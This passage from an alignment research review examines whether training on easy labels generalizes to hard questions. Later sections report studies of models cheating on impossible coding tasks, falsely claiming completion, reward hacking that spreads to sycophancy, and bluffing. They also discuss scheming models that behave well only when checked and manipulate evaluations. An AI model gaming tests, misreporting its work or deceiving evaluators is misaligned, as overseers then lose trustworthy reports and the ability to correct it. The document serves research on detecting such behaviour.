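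This may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that models do better after reinforcement learning when they get only a few attempts, but that their pretrained versions often catch up when both get many. That suggests the pretrained models could already produce the solutions. Zhang and colleagues, however, trained models to solve problems that the pretrained versions almost never solved in 128 attempts. But a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 128 attempts, while 200,000 training attempts would produce it about 20 times, so failure in 128 attempts doesn't show that the pretrained model couldn't produce the solution.

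Coverage also explains little about multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses at random among four options picks the right one 25% of the time, so ten samples include it 94% of the time. Coverage is therefore good on almost every question, and the hard part is choosing between the options without a checker. The clearest successes of easy labels came from multiple-choice tests.

Finally, nobody can compute the coverage profile directly, because the true probability of a response is unknown. *TailSFT* uses pass@K with a large K as a substitute. That works for programs that come with tests and for proofs that software can verify, but on a hard question without an answer key, researchers can't tell whether any of the K attempts was right.

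### Expansion: from labeled questions to unlabeled ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) connects a model's errors on the questions people labeled with its errors on those they didn't, which the Occam bound and the coverage principle don't do. In the paper's setup, a teacher labels some examples, perhaps wrongly, and skips the rest.

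Their running example is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and skips reviews with neither word. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by learning the two words, but this gives it no basis for classifying the other reviews. A linear classifier trained on the same labels, using the activations of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors, also correctly classifies many reviews with neither word.

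To explain the difference, Lang and colleagues give each example a set of neighbors, such as its paraphrases. Let U be any set that makes up more than a fraction q of the unlabeled examples, and let N(U) be all the neighbors of its members. Expansion holds with constant c if:

P(N(U) | labeled) > c · P(U | unlabeled)

With c = 0.5, for example, any set that makes up 20% of the unlabeled examples has neighbors that make up more than 10% of the labeled ones. The theorem requires this only for certain sets related to mistakes the student could make.

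Suppose the student gives every neighbor the same answer, and the correct answer is the same too. A mistake on an unlabeled example then comes with mistakes on its labeled neighbors, so a student that does well on the labeled examples can't be making many mistakes on the others. If the labels are correct, as in easy-only supervision, this argument gives:

hard error ≤ unstable share + max(q, easy error / c)

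The unstable share is the proportion of hard questions for which the student answers some neighbor differently. Suppose that share is 7%, q is 5%, c is 0.5 and the student gets 4% of easy questions wrong. Its error on hard questions is then at most 7% + 8% = 15%. If c is only 0.04, the guarantee rises to 107% and is empty. (Lang and colleagues also prove versions for wrong labels and for students that merely treat most neighbors alike.)

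Unlike the shift bound, this bound can be small even when a classifier could easily distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Its size depends on whether the student treats neighbors alike, which depends on the representation the student got from pretraining.

Lang and colleagues tried to measure expansion on real film reviews. They used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to write neighbors with or without the two telltale words. They trained the student on several samples of the data and used its mistakes to estimate how badly expansion could fail. For reviews the teacher had skipped, the calculated bounds on the student's error were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones. The student's highest errors in five runs were 16% and 29%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%.

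The theory also predicted where the student would improve on its teacher. Of the reviews it labeled, the teacher got 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones wrong. The bound on the student's error was 5% for these negative reviews and 37% for the positive ones, and the student's actual error rates were 4% and 35%.

These numbers are unusually good for a theoretical bound, but they aren't guarantees. Finding the worst possible set of mistakes is intractable, so the researchers used an approximate search, and the true expansion could be lower than they estimated. The estimate also required the correct answers for the skipped reviews. The researchers describe their experiments as limited in scope.

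The theory is also difficult to apply to easy and hard questions because a paraphrase of a hard question is usually just as hard. The neighbors would have to link college physics to fifth-grade science. The definition allows neighbors to be examples with similar activations, so a model that represents all true claims in a similar way might provide the link. But similar activations could also connect claims that merely sound true, and then the theorem would not rule out the model learning the wrong rule.

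*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) measures a related property in language models, "overlap density", which is the share of examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. When the researchers raised this share, the strong model's advantage over its weak teacher generally grew. If easy-only supervision works in a similar way, the most useful easy questions would be those that also contain some of what makes hard questions hard. No one seems to have measured expansion itself between easy and hard questions in a language model.

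### The case for ignoring small-model theory

If theories can start from the pretrained model, researchers might no longer need small-model theory, which describes networks trained from scratch. Its assumptions are false for language models, and it has either made no numerical predictions or made ones that are far too loose.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) provide a more direct test in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They compared experiments on small transformers and five pretrained language models with the predictions of seven theories, including C-RASP, about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers. The small transformers were trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 256. The language models were given a description of each task and three solved examples, with inputs of up to 128 symbols, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

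C-RASP had the best record of the seven. It correctly predicted the results on 13 of 16 tasks for small transformers on longer inputs and 12 of 17 for language models. However, the language models failed on 15 of the 17 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than C-RASP. For the small transformers, predicting failure every time would have been right on only 10 of the 16 tasks. C-RASP's predictive skill therefore seems not to extend to language models.

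Four of the failures were on tasks involving strings of nested brackets, and the unusual answer format for those tasks may have caused them. Without those tasks, C-RASP and the lazy prediction are each correct on 11 of the remaining 13, so the results are still no evidence for the theory.

The language models also failed on long inputs at some tasks that small transformers had learned, such as finding the majority symbol, so pretraining doesn't simply add to the abilities a small network would acquire. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5, a model from 2025, write out its reasoning, it solved most of the tasks at every length tested. The seven theories describe only what a transformer can do in a single pass, but people now mostly use the strongest models with reasoning turned on.

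A theory may correctly predict that a model will fail but give the wrong explanation. C-RASP has no program for parity, and small transformers failed at it, as predicted. But in this experiment they couldn't even fit their training data at length eight, where there are only 256 possible strings. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was training, because some transformer can solve parity at this length.

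### What pretraining has not changed

The strongest reason to keep some small-model theory is that pretraining changes the prior but doesn't remove the need for one, because easy labels still don't determine which rule a model learns when several fit them equally well. The theory's measures of simplicity may be useless for language models, but the risk of learning a shortcut doesn't depend on them. The experiments in which OLMo3 switched between judging truth and judging plausibility are an example of this risk.

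Transfer still weakens as the difficulty gap widens, mildly for Llama-2-70b and more strongly in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues. This also gives small-model theory some support, but pretraining text probably contains fewer good solutions to harder questions, and that poor coverage could explain the decline without shift theory.

There is more specific evidence that limits on length generalization survive pretraining. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied ten tasks in which a model copies a string or finds the symbol next to a given one. Their version of C-RASP includes positional information, which Altabaa and colleagues left out. Six of the tasks have a program in that version, and they proved or cited proofs that the other four don't. They then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 symbols and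 tested it on strings of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks with a program and dropped on the four without one.

The theory's predictions were much less accurate before fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, larger Llama and Qwen models were better at finding the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left, although C-RASP treats the two tasks alike. They copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly up to length 50, even though no C-RASP program can do this for all lengths. They did badly at finding the symbol next to another symbol's first appearance, a task that does have such a program. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference between left and right to the training text, which gives models more practice at continuing forward, and found that fine-tuning largely removed it.

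The predicted weakness in copying did appear on longer inputs. When the models copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, nearly all their errors began at a token that occurred more than once with different continuations. The same ambiguity ruled out the simple lookup program for copying.

A reasonable reading of both studies is that C-RASP describes which tasks a transformer can learn to extend to longer inputs after enough training on the task, rather than what a model will do with three or five examples in a prompt, where what it learned in pretraining matters more. But the fine-tuning test covered only one fairly small model, and Veitsman and colleagues reported results only for runs in which the training loss reached zero.

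### When pretraining lacks the skill

As a compromise, small-model theory might describe what happens when pretraining hasn't taught the model the skill it needs. A model that has never learned to multiply would then be in much the same position as a network with random weights, and would fail on longer problems for the same reasons. GPT-3's failure at long multiplication fits this view, as does the failure of some models to learn school problems after seeing none in pretraining.

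The SmolLM experiment is harder to reconcile with the compromise. Cai and colleagues chose tasks that the model couldn't do before fine-tuning, so the simplest version of the compromise predicts that the amount of pretraining would make no difference. But the model's ability to handle longer inputs improved steadily between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining.

The compromise might still hold if it is about skills rather than tasks. SmolLM hadn't learned reversed addition, but it could have learned to line up two sequences or to keep track of a position, and addition needs both. Before making a prediction, someone would have to list the skills a task needs and find out which ones the model has. Otherwise, defenders of the view could explain any result by assuming that the model had or lacked the necessary skills.

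An experiment that removes a skill from pretraining could decide the matter. Researchers would generate all the pretraining text themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did, and train two sets of models on equal amounts of it. One set would get plenty of practice carrying digits in many kinds of problems. The other would get unrelated text in place of every passage that involves carrying. The researchers would then train both sets on the same short sums and test them on long ones.

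The sums would be written in two formats. The first uses matching letters and reversed answers, and it has a short RASP-L program. The second is the ordinary format, for which Zhou and colleagues found no short program. Small-model theory predicts success on long sums only in the first format. The experiment would test whether the format makes this difference after pretraining.

| View | Carrying included in pretraining | Carrying removed |
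|---|---|---|
| Small-model theory is irrelevant | No clear difference between formats | No clear difference between formats |
| It applies only when the skill is missing | No clear difference between formats | Success only with the short program |
| It still applies after pretraining | Success only with the short program | Success only with the short program |

The researchers should train networks with random weights on the same sums, to confirm that the format matters without pretraining. Each condition would need many runs, because networks trained on identical data can differ in how well they handle longer sums. The researchers should also measure how often each pretrained model solves long sums before it sees any labels, to separate the effect of coverage from that of the format.

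The result would apply to difficulty measured in steps, but might not carry over to questions that are hard because they require an unfamiliar fact. Still, the existing studies each vary only one of the two factors needed. Zhang and colleagues changed what their models learned in pretraining, and Veitsman and colleagues compared tasks with and without a short program in a model whose pretraining they couldn't change.

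## Which theoretical claims would tell alignment researchers most

Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy, but people who want to rely on a model for work they can't check also need it to report honestly what it has done and not to cheat when the honest approach fails.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research. Developers might want a model to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Such a design is hard to score, so they could instead train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks look alike, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments.

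Hase and colleagues took their results to suggest that scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge directly, might be easier than researchers had thought. On this reading, developers could label the questions they are sure about and rely on the model's existing knowledge for the others.

The main objection is that no ground truth exists for the cases that matter. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, makes this point about systems smarter than their supervisors. The essay places current models at a stage where people can still read a transcript, see what went wrong, fix it and try again. The college questions that Hase and colleagues used also belong to this stage, since people can check the answers. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes the default approach as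 training a model on tasks that have verifiers, using it on tasks that don't, and hoping this works.

### Does good conduct carry over to harder tasks?

Researchers can sometimes measure a model's conduct more easily than its accuracy. If they make a task impossible, for example, they know that the honest response is to report the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

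Asking a model about cheating seems to be a poor way to predict whether it will cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. Across five models under three levels of pressure, the correlation between what models endorsed and what they did was 0.30. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower.

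*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a more gradual test using Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Each game offered two ways to cheat and had five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, harder levels allowed fewer guesses. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and in most games. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so a single rate can have a standard error of 16 points, but the repeated trend is stronger evidence than any single rate.

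The models' tendency to cheat when they can't solve a puzzle may not have changed. Suppose a model cheats on half of the puzzles it can't solve honestly and on none of the others. If it can solve 90% of the easy puzzles but only 20% of the hard ones, it will cheat on 5% of the easy puzzles and 40% of the hard ones. Someone who saw only the easy puzzles would think the model was almost always honest. Developers could make better predictions from the rate of cheating on puzzles the model can't solve, but they can estimate that rate from easy tasks only if the model fails at some of them.

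Models can cheat less often on harder tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat during training still cheated on difficult programming problems, but less often than on an easier set. The paper's explanation is that cheating successfully was harder on the difficult problems.

Hard tasks may also put a model into an internal state that easy tasks rarely produce. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories that contained no cheating to find a direction in a model's activations that tracks how badly a task is going. In three models, activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of this direction reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, but subtracting more made the model interpret failed tests as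 passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the state didn't separate runs that ended in cheating from honest failures, so it is at best a partial explanation.

These studies mostly describe how models behave as tasks get harder. A few others tested whether training in simple settings improves behavior in other settings. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained models in 2025 to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. This result is the most encouraging because mistakes on simple questions are much easier to label than hidden objectives.

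Other results are less favorable. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets built around three realistic challenges for methods that use only easy labels or no labels. Combining the two kinds of method sometimes helped, but no technique did reliably well on the three challenges. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a model similar to o4-mini an extra stage of training on documents about aligned AI systems before reinforcement learning. The effect didn't carry over to more realistic tests of the model in conversations and as an agent.

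Bad conduct learned on one kind of task can spread to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36% to 59%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting, misconduct spread further to other subjects when it was trained on tasks the model had learned well, possibly because bad conduct is harder to instill on tasks the model has learned poorly. If good conduct spreads the same way, easy tasks would be a good place to teach it, but this experiment didn't test whether it does.

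There still seems to be no SGR for conduct. Suppose a model cheats on 60% of hard tasks without honesty training, 20% after honesty training on hard tasks, and 30% after honesty training on easy ones. Easy training would then have cut cheating by 30 percentage points, compared with 40 for hard training, for an SGR of 75%. Researchers could run this experiment now on impossible tasks or on games with built-in cheats, because neither requires people to solve the hard tasks.

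### Three criteria for a useful claim

A theoretical claim about easy-to-hard generalization can be correct and still be of little use to developers. It would be most useful if it met three criteria:

- Either answer would change what developers do.
- Researchers can test it without labels on the hard cases.
- It covers conduct as well as accuracy.

The second criterion needs some interpretation, because nobody can confirm a claim about unsolved problems without eventually learning the answers. As stand-ins for unsolved problems, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. Non-experts would supervise the model, and researchers would use the experts' judgments or the known solutions only to grade the result. The prediction may use only information that would also be available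 for an unsolved problem.

### The true answer or the approved one

A model trained on people's ratings of its answers can learn to give either the true answer or the answer a rater would approve. If the raters are right about every easy question, both rules fit their ratings on those questions equally well. But if the raters make a systematic mistake on 2% of the training questions, a model that always gives the true answer matches 98% of their ratings, while one that predicts what they will approve matches all of them, so training favors the wrong rule. Leaving out the questions that raters get wrong, as easy-only supervision tries to do, removes this advantage but doesn't make training favor the truthful rule.

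Telling the truth is also different from being honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable given the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. It warns that an agent rewarded for true answers in training may behave dishonestly outside the training distribution. On easy questions, a capable model's beliefs are usually correct and the raters agree with them, so the data hardly distinguish between true answers, honest answers and answers that raters approve of.

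Simplicity theory should be able to predict which rule a model learns, but it still lacks a measure of simplicity that could explain the switches between truth and plausibility that Wen and colleagues found.

Anthropic recommends a testbed that could settle the question for particular models. Researchers add systematic errors to a correct reward and make sure the model understands them, for example by describing some of them in its prompt. They then train the model on the flawed reward and grade it with the correct one. In one variation, they train only on cases where the flawed reward is very likely to be right, which amounts to easy-only supervision. A theory that predicted truthful answers on the remaining cases would be wrong if the model gave the answers that the flawed reward favors.

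If models learned the truthful rule under conditions developers could recognize, spending money on reliable easy labels would make sense. If they learned the approved rule, more of those labels wouldn't help, and developers would need better ways to judge hard work.

### How fast transfer declines

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. For AI systems, Carlsmith treats evaluating the process as a generalization problem, because people need to know how a system that behaves well where they can check its work will behave where they can't.

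One approach can be illustrated with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can evaluate only levels 1 and 2. Researchers train a model on level 1, check it on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3.

Suppose the model gets 5% of level 1 problems and 10% of level 2 problems wrong. If each level adds five percentage points, it will get 15% of level 3 problems wrong; if each level doubles the error, 20%. Both curves fit the two measurements perfectly, as does one that jumps to 90%. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that the trend from level 1 to level 2 continues. That assumption failed for some of Bansal and colleagues' networks, which did well on moderately large mazes but not on larger ones.

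Developers could make the inference safer by dividing the problems they can check into more levels, which would show more of the curve. They could also train the final model on levels 1 and 2 before using it on level 3. It would then have to generalize only one level beyond its training data, as in the test. They would still have to assume that each one-level step is equally difficult, and problems that nobody has solved are hard to place on a scale.

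The level 2 labels also have to be correct. If raters make mistakes at that level and the model has learned to give answers they approve of, it would seem to transfer perfectly from level 1 to level 2. The trend would then predict equally good results at level 3, where the answers raters approve of may often be false.

Carlsmith adds that the method doesn't work on schemers, or on other systems that successfully manipulate the evidence about how they will generalize. A scheming model covertly pursues its own goals, so it might behave well whenever it expects people to check its work. Its results at level 2 would then be no evidence of how it will behave at level 3, and adding more levels below 3 wouldn't help. He therefore particularly emphasizes detecting and preventing scheming. He also suggests studying the model's internals, though he acknowledges that a capable enough system might manipulate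 that evidence too.

Theory currently predicts only loosely that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap widens. To be useful to alignment researchers, it would have to use measurements at lower difficulty levels to predict a range for performance at the next one. Researchers could then test the model at a level they had held back, and a result outside the range would refute the prediction. They could apply the same method to conduct by tracking how often a model cheats on tasks it can't solve.

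### A sign that the skill is already there

If easy labels mainly bring out skills a model already has, developers would like to detect those skills before training. They could then pay for solutions to hard problems only when the skill is missing, and otherwise buy cheap labels for easy problems. Coverage is the best-developed theoretical measure, but estimating it requires some way to check the model's attempts. A measurement of the model's activations might avoid this, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts success on problems with known answers. That prediction would be refuted if models with high scores often failed after training on easy labels, or if models with low scores often succeeded.

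The main limitation is that a model with a skill may not use it honestly. Carlsmith is especially concerned about systems that could do excellent alignment research but instead flatter their evaluators or cheat on the evaluation.

A sign of future behavior would be more useful, and researchers have begun to look for one. *SimHack* (2026) presents a tool that learns from reference training runs to predict when detectable reward hacking (cheating that earns a high reward) will begin during reinforcement learning. Its predictions captured how the onset shifted when the researchers changed the model size, learning rate, number of attempts or prompt order. The paper recommends the tool for comparing the risks of different training plans rather than for simulating a run in detail. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) similarly aims to predict when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards will teach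 a model to bluff.

These are predictions made before training, as a useful theory would require. But SimHack predicts cheating that researchers can detect, while the dangerous cases on hard tasks involve cheating they can't detect.

### Proofs that some transfer is impossible

A simple proof shows that easy labels alone can't guarantee accuracy on hard questions. Suppose two answer keys agree on every easy question and disagree on every hard one. A learner that sees only the easy answers can't tell which key is right, so it will answer the hard questions the same way in both cases. No answer to a hard question can match both keys, so the learner's hard-question accuracies under the two keys add up to at most 100%.

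This doesn't show that language models will fail, because pretraining may have made one key much more plausible than the other. A more useful theorem would specify what the pretraining text has to contain for easy labels to be enough. Existing results don't specify this, and even C-RASP's guarantee covers only success.

An experiment can show that a valid proof's assumptions don't hold for real models, even though it can't refute the proof itself. If a model trained with only easy labels reliably did what a theorem supposedly ruled out, developers could ignore the theorem.

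Proofs require no labels for hard questions, and they can be about honesty as well as accuracy. A relevant proof would give developers a reason not to rely on easy labels for a certain kind of task, but they would learn almost nothing from failing to find one.

### Evaluators compared with generators

Sun and colleagues showed that an evaluator trained on easy problems can help select correct answers to hard ones. If evaluators generally transfer to harder problems than generators do, developers could train an evaluator on work they can judge and use its scores to train a generator on work they can't. If evaluators don't transfer that far, the generator would learn to produce whatever errors the evaluator misses.

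Theory offers little here beyond Sun and colleagues' intuition that checking is easier than solving. That intuition is less obviously true for a claim such as "this experiment shows that the model is honest" than for a step in a mathematical solution.

To test this claim, researchers could train an evaluator and a generator on the same easy problems and measure both at each higher difficulty level. Comparing their SGRs would be fairer than comparing raw accuracies, because random guessing scores 50% for an evaluator on a balanced set of right and wrong solutions but almost zero for a generator. The claim would be wrong if the evaluator's SGR fell as fast as the generator's.

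So far, evaluators of conduct haven't transferred well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to detect lies, and larger prompted models often did better. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports a similar problem. It measures the probability that a detector scores a random example of cheating above a random honest one (0.5 for guessing). Transfer between sycophancy and a bias toward long answers gave 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from gaming coding tests gave only 0.55 to 0.62. However, both studies changed the kind of misconduct, not the difficulty of the task.

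Testing an evaluator on a fixed set of examples also overstates how well it would do in training. Bowkis and colleagues warn that optimizing work for reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same should apply when the reviewer is a model.

### Which claim would be worth the most

| Claim | Either answer changes decisions | Testable without hard labels | Covers conduct |
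|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model learns the true or the approved answer | Yes | On stand-ins | Yes |
| How fast transfer declines | Yes | Up to the hardest level people can check | Yes, unless the model manipulates the evidence |
| A sign that the skill is present | Yes | Only if the sign doesn't require checking answers | Not by itself |
| Some transfer is impossible | Only if someone finds a proof | Yes | Possibly |
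| Evaluators transfer better than generators | Yes | On stand-ins | Yes, but early results are poor |

The most valuable theory would probably be one that predicted whether a model learns to give true answers or answers that raters approve of, because most of the other claims depend on this. A trend across difficulty levels is misleading if the model has learned to please the raters who supply the labels. An evaluator trained on human judgments can learn the wrong rule just as a generator can, and evidence that a model knows an answer doesn't show that the model will give it. However, theory currently helps least with this question. Predicting how fast performance declines as problems get harder is a more practical target, since researchers could start with datasets they already have.

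### What the research agendas ask for

Several of these questions appear in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how choices such as the optimizer, architecture and data order shape a model's inductive biases, which are roughly its prior.

The agenda criticizes most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution as "post-hoc stories", such as the claim that a model relied on a brittle shortcut, rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. Its two examples are the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A, and many-shot jailbreaking, in which a prompt with many bad examples overcomes a model's safety training. The criticism also applies to the idea that a shortcut caused the failures on large mazes, since nobody had predicted those failures,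 but not to Dziri and colleagues' advance prediction of GPT-3's digit patterns.

AISI asks for general claims about such failures and for the simplest artificial settings where failure is the most likely outcome, such as one where models usually learn what earns approval instead of what is true. AISI also asks whether measures of a model's complexity can predict sudden changes in its honesty during training, and whether theory can put an upper bound on how quickly further fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety constraints. Wen and colleagues tested complexity measures for generalization rather than honesty, but their results give little reason for optimism about predicting changes in honesty.

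Pfau, who works on AISI's alignment team, hopes for a theorem showing that a training method produces honest behavior if training converges, combined with experiments that provide evidence that it has converged. He doesn't expect theory to prove that a model is safe on every input. His approach would move part of the problem from predicting generalization to checking convergence, but he says current theory is also far from being able to check convergence.

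Anthropic's recommendations are more experimental. Besides the testbed, Anthropic suggests comparing tasks that are common in training text with tasks that are new to the model, though it proposes this for weak-to-strong training. The comparison would help show whether easy supervision works only when the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Anthropic also suggests looking for a common structure in honest answers, so that people could recognize honesty without knowing whether an answer is correct. If such a structure existed and also appeared in honest answers to hard questions, it would provide evidence of good conduct that coverage can't.

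*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls for a "generalization science" that can predict from a model's training whether it will generalize in an aligned way. One of its proposals closely resembles easy-only supervision. Developers would first teach a model about a set of good traits, then train it directly on the traits that are easiest to check, in the hope that the others follow. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave a model documents describing a type of AI system with certain flaws. When they trained the model to have some of those flaws, it acquired the rest. This shows that training a model to have some traits in a group can also give it the others, but the researchers knew which traits to look for, and those traits were bad.

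Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) take a more mathematical approach in *Alignment via Generalization*. They represent what people want from a system as a large population of requirements, each with its own test cases, scoring method and passing threshold. A self-driving car, for example, might have separate requirements for ordinary roads and for rare hazards, so that smooth driving can't make up for collisions. They ask whether a system trained on some of the requirements also meets the others.

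They prove that developers can check this by drawing new requirements at random. Suppose a system misses the threshold by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements, with losses measured from 0 to 1. To have at most a probability δ of missing the problem, it is enough to test

2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with ln 2 / (2γ²) cases for each,

rounding both numbers up. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, that is 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in total. The result holds however developers trained the system, as long as they don't change it in response to the test.

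The guarantee covers only the population from which developers draw the requirements, and developers have to be able to score every case. If they leave out work that nobody can judge, the guarantee doesn't cover that work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements extends to requirements the system hasn't encountered.
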